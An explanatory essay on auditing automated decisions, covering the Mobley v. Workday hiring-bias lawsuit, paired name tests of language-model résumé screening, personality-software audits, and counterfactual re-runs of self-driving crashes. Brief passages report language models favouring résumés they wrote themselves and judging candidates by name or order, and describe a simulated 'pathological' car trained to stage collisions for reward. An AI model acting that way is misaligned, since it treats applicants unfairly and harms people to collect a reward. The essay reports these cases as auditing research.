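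She allowed the disparate-impact claims to go ahead that July. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied on the number of rejections, the wide range of jobs, Mobley's claim that he was qualified for all of them, and the timing of emails like the 1:50 a.m. rejection from Unum. Together with his allegation that Workday's systems relied on biased training data, these made it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. That was enough for the claims to proceed, but he would need much more evidence to win.

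A rough calculation shows that a hundred rejections prove little. The plaintiffs, citing testimony from a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting product in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers. These figures, from a Reuters report relayed in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), amount to roughly one offer for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications independently had that chance of an offer, a hundred failures in a row would happen to about one such applicant in 2,700. If his chance was 3% because he applied for competitive jobs, that would happen to about one in 21. Many people will have a record like his without having done anything wrong or been discriminated against.

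So the case needed other applicants. On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claims. People have to opt in to a collective action, and her approval only allowed them to be told about the lawsuit and invited to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described the standard Mobley had to meet as a low bar.

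The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's definition of that phrase, Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application and produced a result other than a recommendation to hire. Workday must also have either passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. The collective excludes people whom an employer removed with its own filter, even if the filter ran on Workday's platform.

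Workday objected that the effect of its tools could vary between employers. Lin replied that this happens in nearly every large disparate-impact case. She cited a sex discrimination case against Costco, in which the company's expert wanted to analyse promotions region by region and noted that some regions showed no discrimination. The court was unpersuaded, partly because Costco's promotion practices came from the top. In Lin's view, plaintiffs can use statistics to prove the overall effect of one policy even if some employers show no effect.

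This is consistent with the lesson of the two fair employers. The plaintiffs can estimate the overall effect by adding up the shortfalls within each job, including jobs with no shortfall. They would go wrong only if they pooled the raw pass rates across jobs.

Workday also argued that Mobley and the four people who had joined him by then lacked the minimum qualifications for some of the jobs and had received some interviews or offers. Lin held that this did not exclude them. A person who has to compete on unequal terms is injured even if he would not have been hired anyway, so the plaintiffs can seek an order to stop the practice without proving that they were the best candidates. To win damages, they may have to show more about their qualifications.

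In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to people scored by HiredScore, a set of AI features that Workday had acquired. In March 2026, HR Dive reported, she rejected the argument that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants. Accepting it could have ended the age claims. She later refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether applicants could bring disparate-impact claims under that law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

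### The June 2026 ruling on proxies

One of the plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, claims that Workday's tools disadvantaged her because of a disability. After Lin found her first attempt inadequate, Hughes added that hiring algorithms can pick up signs of ill health, such as medical leave or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. ITPro lists gaps in employment history among these signs. Workday objected that Lin had not given Hughes permission to add this theory.

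Lin ruled on 22 June 2026 that the new allegations fell within what she had already allowed Hughes to fix (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She did not find that Workday's tools use employment gaps, or that penalising gaps would be unlawful, so Hughes still has to prove the allegation.

The same ruling let the plaintiffs use California's anti-discrimination law, because they allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. Lin dismissed a claim by another plaintiff, FaithLinh Rowe, that she was discriminated against as an Asian American, because Rowe had added it without asking permission. ITPro reported after this ruling that a class action would go ahead, but the plaintiffs did not ask for a class action until September.

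### The September class motion and Workday's answer

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action. Unlike a collective, a class can cover people who never signed up, so this one could include millions. Hoff (2026) reports that the plaintiffs argue individual suits would be unrealistic because the case is so expensive and complex. They also want separate subclasses for race, sex, age and disability.

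The motion contains the first large-scale statistics in the case. They are the plaintiffs' evidence, and the court has not yet ruled on them. Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies against class actions, summarised them in a podcast. The plaintiffs say that rejection rates differed from expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. They claim a still larger disparity for Black women.

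Luck is a very poor explanation for those numbers. But they don't show how large the disparities are, because with enough applicants, a difference of half a percentage point would produce 18 standard deviations. They also don't show what caused the disparities. Much depends on how the plaintiffs' expert calculated the "expected" rates. A gap of 18 standard deviations would be a serious problem for Workday if the expert calculated those rates separately for each job, but it could mean much less if the expert pooled different employers.

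The plaintiffs also argue that many rejections came very quickly, often in the evening, overnight or at weekends. This timing could help show that software made the decisions. To show that the software disadvantaged Black applicants or women, the plaintiffs would need evidence that those groups received quick rejections more often than similar applicants for the same jobs.

Workday answered on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny summarises. One opposes the class action, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that because employers make the decisions, the court would have to examine each job separately to decide whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent.

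Its criticism of the statistics is more damaging, if accurate. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The disparities Duane Morris reports are for race and sex, which is consistent with Workday's claim that the data lack ages. All 15,000 people in the collective are suing over age, so the 18-standard-deviation result would not help them.

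An expert could estimate the missing ages from graduation years, as Lin expected the parties to do when notifying older applicants. The estimates would be imperfect because some people leave those dates off. Workday noted in 2025 that Mobley and other plaintiffs had sometimes done so. The expert would also need the applicant records, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a magistrate judge refused in May 2026 to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data.

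Workday also repeats that nobody has shown that its AI scored most of the people in the collective. The plaintiffs' declarations mention 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, so fewer than one in five of these employers were using one. People who applied only to employers without a disputed feature switched on could not belong to the collective.

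Workday also concludes from the same declarations that applicants met with rejection or silence whether or not the employer had switched the features on. This argument is weaker because most applications fail everywhere, so rejected people will tell similar stories about any employer. To find out whether the software caused a disparity, an expert would have to compare the gap between groups at employers with the feature on to the gap at employers with it off. Comparing the same employer before and after it switched the feature on would be better, because employers that choose AI screening may differ from those that don't. Workday told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled AI features, so part of the data for such a comparison appears to exist.

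Lawyers for the named plaintiffs did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment on the November filings, according to Bot Mutiny. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. When she approved the collective in 2025, she left several of Workday's arguments for this stage, including one about whether its AI works uniformly. She will now examine the evidence more strictly.

Private lawsuits like this one have become more important because the federal government has pulled back. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job-discrimination law, backed Mobley early in the case. In the Duane Morris podcast, Maatman says President Trump's 2025 executive order has since ruled out disparate-impact theories, at least in the commission's own actions.

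### The candidates nobody hired

Even if the plaintiffs prove a disparity in selection rates, they will not have shown that the software rejected strong candidates. Selection rates measure only what share of applicants got through, and nobody observes how a rejected person would have performed in the job.

Suppose a screen passes 300 of 1,000 applicants, the employer hires them all, and 240 turn out well, a success rate of 80%. The employer's records would look the same whether 70 or 420 of the 700 rejected applicants would have been good at the job. If the employer trains a new model on those records, the model will have no examples of rejected people who would have succeeded.

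An employer could estimate how many rejected applicants would have done well by hiring a few of them at random, regardless of score. If it hired 50 of the 700 rejected applicants and 30 did well, the estimate would be about 60%, with a margin of roughly 14 percentage points either way because the sample is small. Few employers want to hire people they expect to fail, so they could more realistically interview the randomly chosen applicants instead. That costs less but measures only who interviews well.

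In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), the Columbia University economist Cowgill reported an experiment at a company that used a model to score applicants for technical jobs. The company randomly chose some of the applicants who scored above a threshold and interviewed them automatically, while its human screeners decided on the others as usual. The interviewers did not know how each candidate had been selected. Candidates the model favoured but the screeners would have rejected did better in interviews than those the screeners chose, so the screeners had evidently been rejecting strong candidates.

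The experiment predates today's language models, so it does not show how well current products work. The company also did not give random interviews to people who scored below the threshold, so Cowgill could not tell how many strong candidates the model missed, which is what someone in Mobley's position would want to know.

Investigators can sometimes learn about rejected candidates without an experiment. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Li, Raymond and Bergman studied a company whose screeners varied in how many people they let through. Applicants were assigned to lenient or strict screeners more or less by chance, so the researchers used the difference to estimate how good the borderline candidates were. They found that a model designed to try out less familiar kinds of applicants picked a better and more diverse group of candidates than the screeners did. A conventional model, trained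 to favour people like past successes, also picked better candidates but selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Comparing screeners works only for people whom at least some screeners would accept. If every employer uses software that gives someone a low score, and every recruiter follows it, investigators have no lenient decisions to learn from.

All of these methods produce averages. If 60% of the people rejected for a job were strong candidates, that would be a good reason to distrust the screen, but it would not show whether Mobley was among the 60%.

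### Fleet crash rates

A robotaxi company can see how each of its trips ends but not how a human would have driven the same trip, so it compares its crash rate with an estimate for human drivers. Waymo estimates that, through the end of 2025, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers in the same cities, 83% fewer that triggered an airbag and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

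These are the company's own figures, and their value depends on whether the human drivers faced comparable conditions. A fleet that stayed off freeways would need to be compared with human driving on ordinary streets. Pooling data from different conditions can mislead here, as it does in hiring. The individual crash reports make the figures more believable, though. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, which Waymo had reported to federal regulators between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another 24, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction or crashed into a moving one. Two crashes did not involve contact with the Waymo, and in the remaining four the fault was mixed or unclear. The descriptions come from Waymo, so this isn't an independent check, but a car stopped at a red light is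 unlikely to be at fault when it is hit from behind.

A system with a low injury rate can still make bad decisions. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 pedestrians over the miles Waymo drove. A 92% reduction would leave eight injuries, and a careful driver might have avoided all of them. Those eight may not be among the original 100, because a computer that never gets drunk or tired will prevent many crashes that people cause but may cause others that people would avoid.

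In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. Unable to continue, it stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain. Neither vehicle hit the Waymo, but a human driver probably would not have stopped there.

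Crash statistics leave out bad decisions that don't cause a crash. The Waymo that passed a stopped school bus in Austin did not hit anyone, so it left the injury rate unchanged. Investigators who looked only at injuries would have had no reason to examine why the car passed the bus.

Among the 78 crashes, Understanding AI found only one in which a moving Waymo hit a person or another vehicle and could plausibly bear some responsibility. It was the collision with the student in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit her, and that a human could not have slowed as quickly. The car was within the 25 mph limit, but it was beside a queue of cars outside a school during morning drop-off, 40 feet from a zone with a 15 mph limit. Waymo's record makes it likely that its cars usually leave enough room for pedestrians, but it can't establish whether 17 mph was a sensible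 speed in those conditions.

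## Tests that change one detail of an application

In a paired test, an auditor invents two applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the name, and compares the decisions. Because the applicants are invented, the auditor doesn't have to argue about which differences between them to control for.

Economists first used the method on human employers. For a 2004 paper, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points. Software is easier to test because an auditor can send it thousands of applications without wasting recruiters' time.

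### Counting the decisions that flip

Suppose an auditor sends a model 1,000 pairs of applications, with a white-sounding name on one copy and a Black-sounding name on the other. In 940 pairs, the model makes the same decision for both copies. In the other 60, it selects only the white-named copy for an interview in 42 pairs and only the Black-named copy in 18.

The 940 matching pairs give no evidence that the model prefers either group. If it had no preference, the 60 flips should split roughly evenly, like 60 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is. The auditor squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their total:

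(42 − 18)² / 60 = 576 / 60 = 9.6

Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about once in 500 tests, so p is about 0.002. The gap is 3.1 standard deviations, the square root of 9.6. Some researchers, including Gao and colleagues, subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it. This more cautious version gives 8.8 here.

The net effect is 24 decisions in 1,000, or 2.4 percentage points. If the model selects 500 of the white-named copies and 476 of the Black-named ones for interviews, the impact ratio is 0.95, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. A paired test can therefore show that a model responds to names even when its selection rates satisfy that rule.

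The p-value of 0.002 is valid only if the auditor tested just one detail. An auditor who tests 30 details will probably find a striking result by chance. The usual correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 30, which gives about 0.0017, so a p-value of 0.002 would narrowly miss the threshold.

Because the auditor chose which copy got which name, a result like this is good evidence that names affected the model's decisions on those résumés, with those job postings and settings. It is much weaker evidence about any one applicant. The model rejected 524 Black-named copies, and 42 of those résumés (8%) passed under the other name. Most of the rejected applicants would have failed under either name, and the test can't show whether a real applicant was rejected because of their name.

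The net effect can also hide arbitrary decisions. If the 60 flips had split 30 each way, McNemar's statistic and the net effect would both be zero, even though the two applications in each of those 60 pairs received different decisions. The names might have caused those flips, or the flips might be noise, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same application. To find out, the auditor should also submit pairs of identical applications and count how often those flip.

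### Re-running one applicant's file

Someone in Derek Mobley's position would rather have his own application tested. An investigator could change its graduation date, run it again and see whether the result changes.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes running this test on every applicant. The method scores the application, replaces the details that reveal age, race or sex with those of the better-treated group, and scores it again. It flags the decision if the change moves the score across the cut-off. With a cut-off of 70, it would flag a three-point penalty for someone who would otherwise have scored 71, but not a 15-point penalty for someone who would otherwise have scored 55 and been rejected anyway.

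Barach had no hiring data, so he used two public datasets, one of census records and one of criminal defendants. Reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest would have found 55% of the people harmed, compared with 6% if they had chosen cases by group membership. But Barach counted a person as harmed if replacing the protected details turned a rejection into an acceptance, so the result shows only that the method is good at finding such reversals. He did not check them against independent evidence of discrimination, and he acknowledges that the method misses any proxy that nobody thought to replace.

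Re-running an application with one detail changed can explain an individual decision only if the investigator recreates the original conditions. The first step is to check whether the unaltered application is still rejected. If it isn't, something has changed, and the re-run can't explain the original decision.

The software may have changed since the decision. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), Rhea, Markey and colleagues submitted identical résumés twice to two products that infer personality from an applicant's text. Crystal gave the same scores immediately and a month later, but Humantic AI gave a few people slightly different scores even when the researchers ran the résumés back to back. An investigator therefore needs the version that made the decision, along with the employer's settings and cut-off at the time. If the software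 ranks applicants against one another, the investigator also needs the other applications.

The re-run also has to use the same job posting. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with six models, differences in scores by race depended on the posting's wording. When the models played job seekers, Black personas had the lowest scores for postings with what the paper calls coded-exclusion language. A re-run with a tidied-up posting could miss an effect like this.

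If the software can give different answers to the same application, the investigator needs to run both versions many times. Suppose Mobley's original file passed in 2 of 20 runs, and a copy with a later graduation date passed in 17 of 20. That would be strong evidence that the date mattered, but it would not prove that the date decided the original result, because the original file sometimes passes and the edited copy sometimes fails. If the counts were 9 and 11, the investigator could conclude very little.

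### File formats, glasses and bookshelves

Auditors can also change details that should not affect anyone's assessment, such as the file format of a résumé. If the hiring tool's assessments change as a result, that is a problem even when as many applicants gain as lose.

Rhea and colleagues collected résumés and LinkedIn profiles from 94 graduate students at New York University and ran them through Crystal and Humantic AI between November 2020 and September 2021. They measured how closely each tool's rankings of the students matched when it was given two versions of the same material. A correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers required a correlation of at least 0.90, which a standard reference on psychological testing gives as the bare minimum for decisions about individuals.

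Crystal failed the file-format test. Its scores for PDF and plain-text résumés had a correlation of 0.82 for dominance and 0.83 for influence. Two students' steadiness scores rose from around 30 to around 60 when Crystal read a PDF instead of plain text, and the reverse happened to two others. The typical score barely changed, so a student could not have gained an advantage by always choosing PDF, and an auditor who checked only the net effect would have found nothing wrong.

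Humantic AI's scores changed little with the résumé's file format but substantially when the résumé included a link to the applicant's LinkedIn page. Correlations between scores with and without the link ranged from 0.08 for extraversion to 0.69. The researchers ran the two versions about four months apart, so changes to the software or the LinkedIn pages may explain part of the difference. But when they re-ran the same résumés after 31 days, every correlation was above 0.96, so gradual changes to the software are unlikely to be the main reason.

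An earlier experiment suggests a probable explanation. The researchers had submitted résumés that were blank except for an email address that Humantic AI had previously seen beside a LinkedIn link. The software returned the same personality scores, so it was evidently using the email address to retrieve a stored profile. In one case it linked a student's LinkedIn page to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference. The researchers therefore removed names, email addresses and other identifiers from the résumés when they later tested the effect of the LinkedIn link. Changing one detail at a time can sometimes reveal part of how a system works, even when the auditor can't see its code.

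In 2021, the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk ran a similar test on video interview software from Retorio, a Munich company. The software estimates an applicant's personality from voice, speech, gestures and facial expressions. Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes several hundred clips. In some, an actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. In others, video producers altered existing recordings of a varied group of people. The altered recordings are stronger evidence because an actress can't repeat a performance exactly.

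Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that Retorio's software rated an actress as less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. It rated one man as much more conscientious when he had a bookshelf or art in the background. Darkening a Black woman's video made the software rate her as less agreeable and more neurotic. Changes to the audio had little effect on any of the results. Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That is probably true, but it is a poor defence because Retorio had promised that its product would be more objective than a human interviewer.

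In another study, random changes in clothing or lighting produced radically different personality readings, according to a University of Cambridge announcement carried by Lab Manager as *Claims AI Can Boost Workplace Diversity Are ‘Spurious and Dangerous’*. Rhea and colleagues also mention phone-interview software that gave candidates scores for English when they had spoken only German or Chinese. These products may have changed since, so the results don't establish how they behave today.

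Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that some language models judge candidates on irrelevant grounds, favouring résumés they wrote themselves or responding to the order in which candidates appear. An auditor can test for order by presenting the same two candidates in both orders. If the model picks whoever comes first each time, it is responding to position. To test for self-preference, the auditor can have two models rewrite one person's résumé and see whether each prefers its own version. Both versions must contain the same facts, because a version with an impressive achievement added may deserve to win. Order matters only when an employer asks a model to compare candidates directly, but self-preference may affect the many applicants who now use a chatbot to polish their résumés without knowing which model will read them.

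### Why tests with names disagree

Tests that change only the applicant's name have produced conflicting results on language models. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that the models it tested favoured white-associated names.

Gao and colleagues found the same preference for white names in the oldest of their 14 models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023. In 24,024 pairs, it favoured the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear preference. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. Most of the later models also favoured women.

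*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied factors that models leave out of their stated reasons. It found effects of roughly 3 to 5 points in favour of women and Black-associated names. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless copies and found that some models marked the named ones down while others marked them up.

| Test | Models | Task | Comparison |
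|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Text-matching models | Match résumés to job descriptions | Names associated with different groups |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models released from 2023 to 2026 | Answer yes or no to one short profile | Black and white names; male and female names |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Read a résumé and job description, give reasons and decide | Names, pronouns and explicit mentions of a group |
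| *Fairness Is Not Enough* | Several models | Rate a résumé | Named and nameless copies |

The age of the model may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed how they adjust models after initial training, first pushing them away from white names and later towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that explanation, moving from 2.1 points in favour of white names to 0.6 in favour of Black names and then to roughly zero. But this is still a hypothesis, because only one model in the study dates from 2023 and the researchers compared finished models without varying the training.

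Results also depend on the kind of model. A text-matching model turns a résumé and a job description into lists of numbers and measures how close they are. It doesn't answer questions about whom to interview, so training that makes a chatbot answer them fairly may have little effect on it. This could explain why Wilson and Caliskan found a preference for white names in 2024 while the chat models released that year did not show one.

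Differences in prompting seem to explain less. Gao and colleagues required a one-word answer and turned off the models' reasoning where they could, while Arcuschin and colleagues had the models reason before answering. Both studies mostly found preferences in the same direction.

The choice of comparison can hide an effect. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that one version of Gemini scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had no name. If the three penalties were equal, a test that compared only Black and white names would find no gap.

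An investigator therefore can't assume that a hiring tool favours white names, or Black names, just because some language model did. An average preference for one group also doesn't protect everyone in it. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names in the study by Gao and colleagues, but the published figures imply that it chose only the white-named copy in about 1,460 pairs and only the Black-named copy in about 2,180.

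### Names, invented résumés and real products

Employers or models may associate a name with social class, age, religion or nationality as well as race, so a gap in results between two names doesn't show which association caused it. Auditors can reduce this problem by using many names for each group, as Gao and colleagues did, and by signalling the trait in other ways. Arcuschin and colleagues changed pronouns as well as first names. If both changes have the same effect, gender is a more likely explanation than something peculiar to one name. An applicant who loses an interview because of her name is harmed whichever trait the model responded to, but a court may need to know which trait it was.

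In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), Drage and Mackereth criticise hiring companies that claim to remove race and gender from their products. They argue that race and gender are systems of power rather than attributes that anyone can isolate. The same criticism applies to a test that treats race as a name on a résumé. Racism may have affected which school a person attended and which jobs they were offered, but the test holds both fixed. I think the criticism is right about what the test leaves out, but it doesn't undermine the finding that changing a name changed a decision. Outcome statistics can capture some of the wider disadvantage, though they can't isolate the effect of the name.

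Invented applications can also be unrealistic. Arcuschin and colleagues changed "Neil" to "Neila" in one edit, and their paper includes a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, a combination they acknowledge is unlikely. Gao and colleagues gave the models a short structured profile and only the employer, job title, location and date of the posting, with no description of the work. With so little information, a model might give a name more weight than it would with a full résumé, or less if it approved nearly everyone.

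These tests work better with better materials. Arcuschin and colleagues started from professional résumés paired with job descriptions and used another model to filter out edits that changed more than the intended detail. But even with realistic résumés, the effect size depends on how many applicants are near the cut-off. A model could favour white names by the same number of points in two tests but change 60 decisions in one and none in the other, because every applicant in the second was clearly qualified.

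The most important objection for a lawsuit is that most of the name tests use language models on their own, while employers buy finished products. A vendor may remove names before the application reaches the model, combine the model with other software or let each employer choose its own cut-off. Workday says that Candidate Skills Match compares skills. If that is accurate, changing the name should have no effect, but that result would not rule out that one of Workday's tools responds to employment gaps or graduation dates.

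It is best to test the product itself, as Rhea and colleagues and Bayerischer Rundfunk did. Rhea and colleagues spent about $3,000 on subscriptions, which is cheap compared with a lawsuit. Because they tested only the personality scores, they could not see which applicants an employer would have hired. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined so that they would stay independent. They had no evidence that the company changed its software in response, but they could not rule it out.

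## Re-running a driving decision under changed conditions

Although investigators cannot repeat a crash the way an auditor can resubmit a job application, they can run the car's software again on the data it recorded. They rebuild the crash from the logs, change one fact, and check whether the software makes a different decision.

As with a job application, investigators first re-run the unaltered case to check that the software reproduces the logged labels, predictions and braking, and then change one fact. For example, an investigator with Cruise's software could correct the faulty map from the San Francisco crash, replay the moments after the impact and see whether the car stays where it is. If it does, the car would not have dragged the woman without the map error. If the car still sets off, correcting the map would not have been enough to protect her.

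The recording becomes less useful once the re-run departs from what happened, because the car's cameras filmed the street only from where the car actually was. If the software brakes a second earlier in the re-run, the car will soon be a few metres behind its recorded position, and its cameras didn't capture the view from there at that moment. Investigators can stop at that point if they only want to know what the software would have decided. To find out whether the car would still have hit someone, they have to simulate what comes next.

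### What investigators need to keep

A re-run explains the original decision only if investigators have these things:

- The exact software version and its settings. The NTSB identifies the software in the Santa Monica car as Waymo's fifth-generation system, but a label that broad could cover many updates.
- The raw sensor data. A saved list of detected objects is enough to test the planner, but it can't show why perception missed something that isn't on the list.
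- The map the car was using. Companies correct their maps, so a re-run on the current one could make the error disappear.
- The random settings. Some planners choose a path by sampling possible futures, and a different sequence of random numbers can lead to a different choice. Engineers can reproduce the sequence if they saved the number that started it, called the seed.
- A model of how other road users would have reacted. The simplest approach replays everyone exactly as recorded, which is reasonable for a person who never noticed the car. But if the car brakes earlier than it did, a recorded driver behind it will drive straight through it. A model in which people respond avoids this, but the result then depends on how the modeller expects people to behave.

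Even if a company saves its software, data, map and random seeds, it has no record of how other road users would have reacted under the changed conditions. Investigators should therefore try several models of those reactions and check whether the result stays the same. If the seed is missing, they can run each version of the scenario many times and compare how often the car brakes.

### A planner that weighs injury against delay

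A re-run can show that the car would have braked if the facts had been different. To judge the choice the car did make, investigators also need to know what the planner was weighing. Suppose a planner gives each option a cost and picks the cheapest:

Cost = 1,000 × probability of injury + seconds of delay + harshness of braking

The car is approaching a row of parked vehicles, and someone may be about to step out.

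| Option | Probability of injury | Injury cost | Delay | Harshness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.006 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Brake | 0.002 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

The car continues, because 6 is less than 8. (These numbers are for illustration. A real car that accepted a 0.6% chance of injury at every row of parked vehicles would hurt someone about once in 170 rows.)

A higher injury weight would reverse the decision. Braking lowers the probability of injury by 0.004 but adds a 6-point penalty for delay and harshness, so the two options tie when the weight is 6 divided by 0.004, or 1,500. Above that, the car brakes. A higher estimate of the injury risk from continuing would also reverse the decision. At an estimate of 0.012, the penalty for continuing would have been 12 points, and the car would have braked with the weight still at 1,000.

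A poor trade-off and poor perception look identical to a bystander, since the car drives on in both cases, but the logged terms distinguish them. If the log shows a risk of 0.006 and the real risk was 0.012, perhaps because the software missed a child's feet under a parked van, then perception or prediction failed. If 0.006 was about right, the planner continued because of the weight that somebody gave to injuries. Engineers who confuse the two may make the wrong repair. For example, raising the weight doesn't protect a pedestrian the software missed completely, because any weight multiplied by a risk of zero is zero.

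Investigators can't tell from the log whether 0.006 was a good estimate. They can't tell from the crash either, since events with a 0.6% chance sometimes happen. They would have to look at many occasions on which the software logged that risk and continued. If the estimate was accurate, about 60 out of 10,000 should have ended in an injury, while 120 would suggest that the true risk was about twice the estimate. No company should let that many injuries happen, so in practice investigators would have to rely on near misses and simulation.

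All of this depends on the car having logged the terms. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a car record a justification for each action and a figure for the remaining risk. A planner like this one already computes that figure, so the car only needs to save it. An end-to-end model may have no such terms to log. Investigators can still re-run it in an altered scene to see whether its path changes, but they may be unable to tell whether it failed to detect the danger or gave it too little weight.

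### Explaining a trade-off

Reward decomposition explains the planner's choice by reporting the penalty for each goal separately instead of the total. Compared with continuing, braking lowers the injury penalty by 4 points but raises the delay penalty by 4 and the harshness penalty by 2.

If engineers wrote the planner by hand, they only need to print the terms it uses to score each action. Separating those terms is harder with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, because such a system often produces a single score for each action. Developers can train it to predict a separate score for each goal, but those scores explain the decision faithfully only if the system chooses by adding them up.

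A contrastive explanation compares the choice with an alternative the questioner has in mind. Someone who asks why the car didn't brake could learn that braking would have reduced the risk of injury from 0.6% to 0.2% but caused a four-second delay and a hard stop. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, divide such methods into those that contrast the outcomes of two actions and those that contrast the objectives behind them.

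They also argue that counterfactuals designed for one-off classifications do not carry over directly to systems that take a sequence of actions, because those actions depend on goals and plans as well as on the current scene. For example, the Uber car in Tempe was slowing for a right turn when it hit the woman. An investigator who re-ran the software with the woman removed might have seen the car slow anyway and not known why. Changing the route to go straight on would have shown that the turn was the reason.

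Engineers can also rank the goals instead of weighting them. A planner might choose the option with the lowest risk of injury and consider delay only to break a tie. In the example it would brake, and the explanation would simply be that braking was less risky. But it would also brake to reduce the risk from 0.0021 to 0.0020, so it would rarely make progress. Engineers could fix this by having the planner treat risks within, say, 0.005 of each other as equal. The gap in the example is 0.004, so the car would once again continue. The decision now depends on the margin, which someone has to choose, just as someone had to choose the weight.

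Explanations can make that choice easier to argue about. With a weight of 1,000, the planner treats one injury as equivalent to 1,000 seconds of delay, or about 17 minutes. With the break-even weight of 1,500, it is 25 minutes. Most people would find both figures shockingly low. But nobody can find the right figure in the log or by re-running the decision. Any finite weight means accepting some injuries for the sake of speed, and with an infinite weight the car would never move. The choice is a question of fairness as well as efficiency, because the time saved goes mostly to passengers while pedestrians often bear the risk. A regulator or jury can learn from an explanation that the car would have braked with any weight above 1,500, but they have to decide for themselves whether the company should have used one.

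### Putting the program to a solver

A re-run tests one altered scene at a time. It may show that a car still enters a junction when the other vehicle is a metre further back, but not whether the car would have waited at one and a half metres, or at two. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to cover a whole range of scenes with one question by translating the car's program into logic. The paper's tool, soid, works in four steps.

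1. It encodes the program. A technique called symbolic execution works through the code with unknowns in place of some of the numbers. Wherever the code branches, for instance on whether another car is signalling, the tool follows every branch that could occur and records the condition for taking it. The result is a formula that links the inputs to the decision.
2. It encodes the log as a list of equations. One might state that the other car's position was 1.376 and another that its right turn signal was on.
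3. The investigator asks a question. It can be about what the car did, what it *might* have done in at least one altered scene, or what it *would* have done in all of them. To alter the scene, the investigator replaces a logged value with another value or a range, such as any position from 1.0 to 1.5. The tool leaves out the original scene, so the answer can't rest on what really happened.
4. A solver, which is a program that determines whether any values can make a formula true, looks for the answer. If the question is whether the car would always have entered the junction, the solver searches for a scene in which it stays put. If no such scene exists, that is a proof. If one does, the solver returns it, and the investigator can use it to choose the next question.

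The main example is a simulated crash at a junction. The automated car sees that another car is signalling right and enters the junction without the right of way. The other car goes straight instead, and they collide. Judson and colleagues trained three versions of the automated car that all behave this way. The "standard" version received a heavy penalty for crashing but also a reward for speed. The "impatient" version received a reward only for speed. The "pathological" version earned 500 points for a collision and 50 for finishing its trip, as a car designed to stage crashes for insurance money might.

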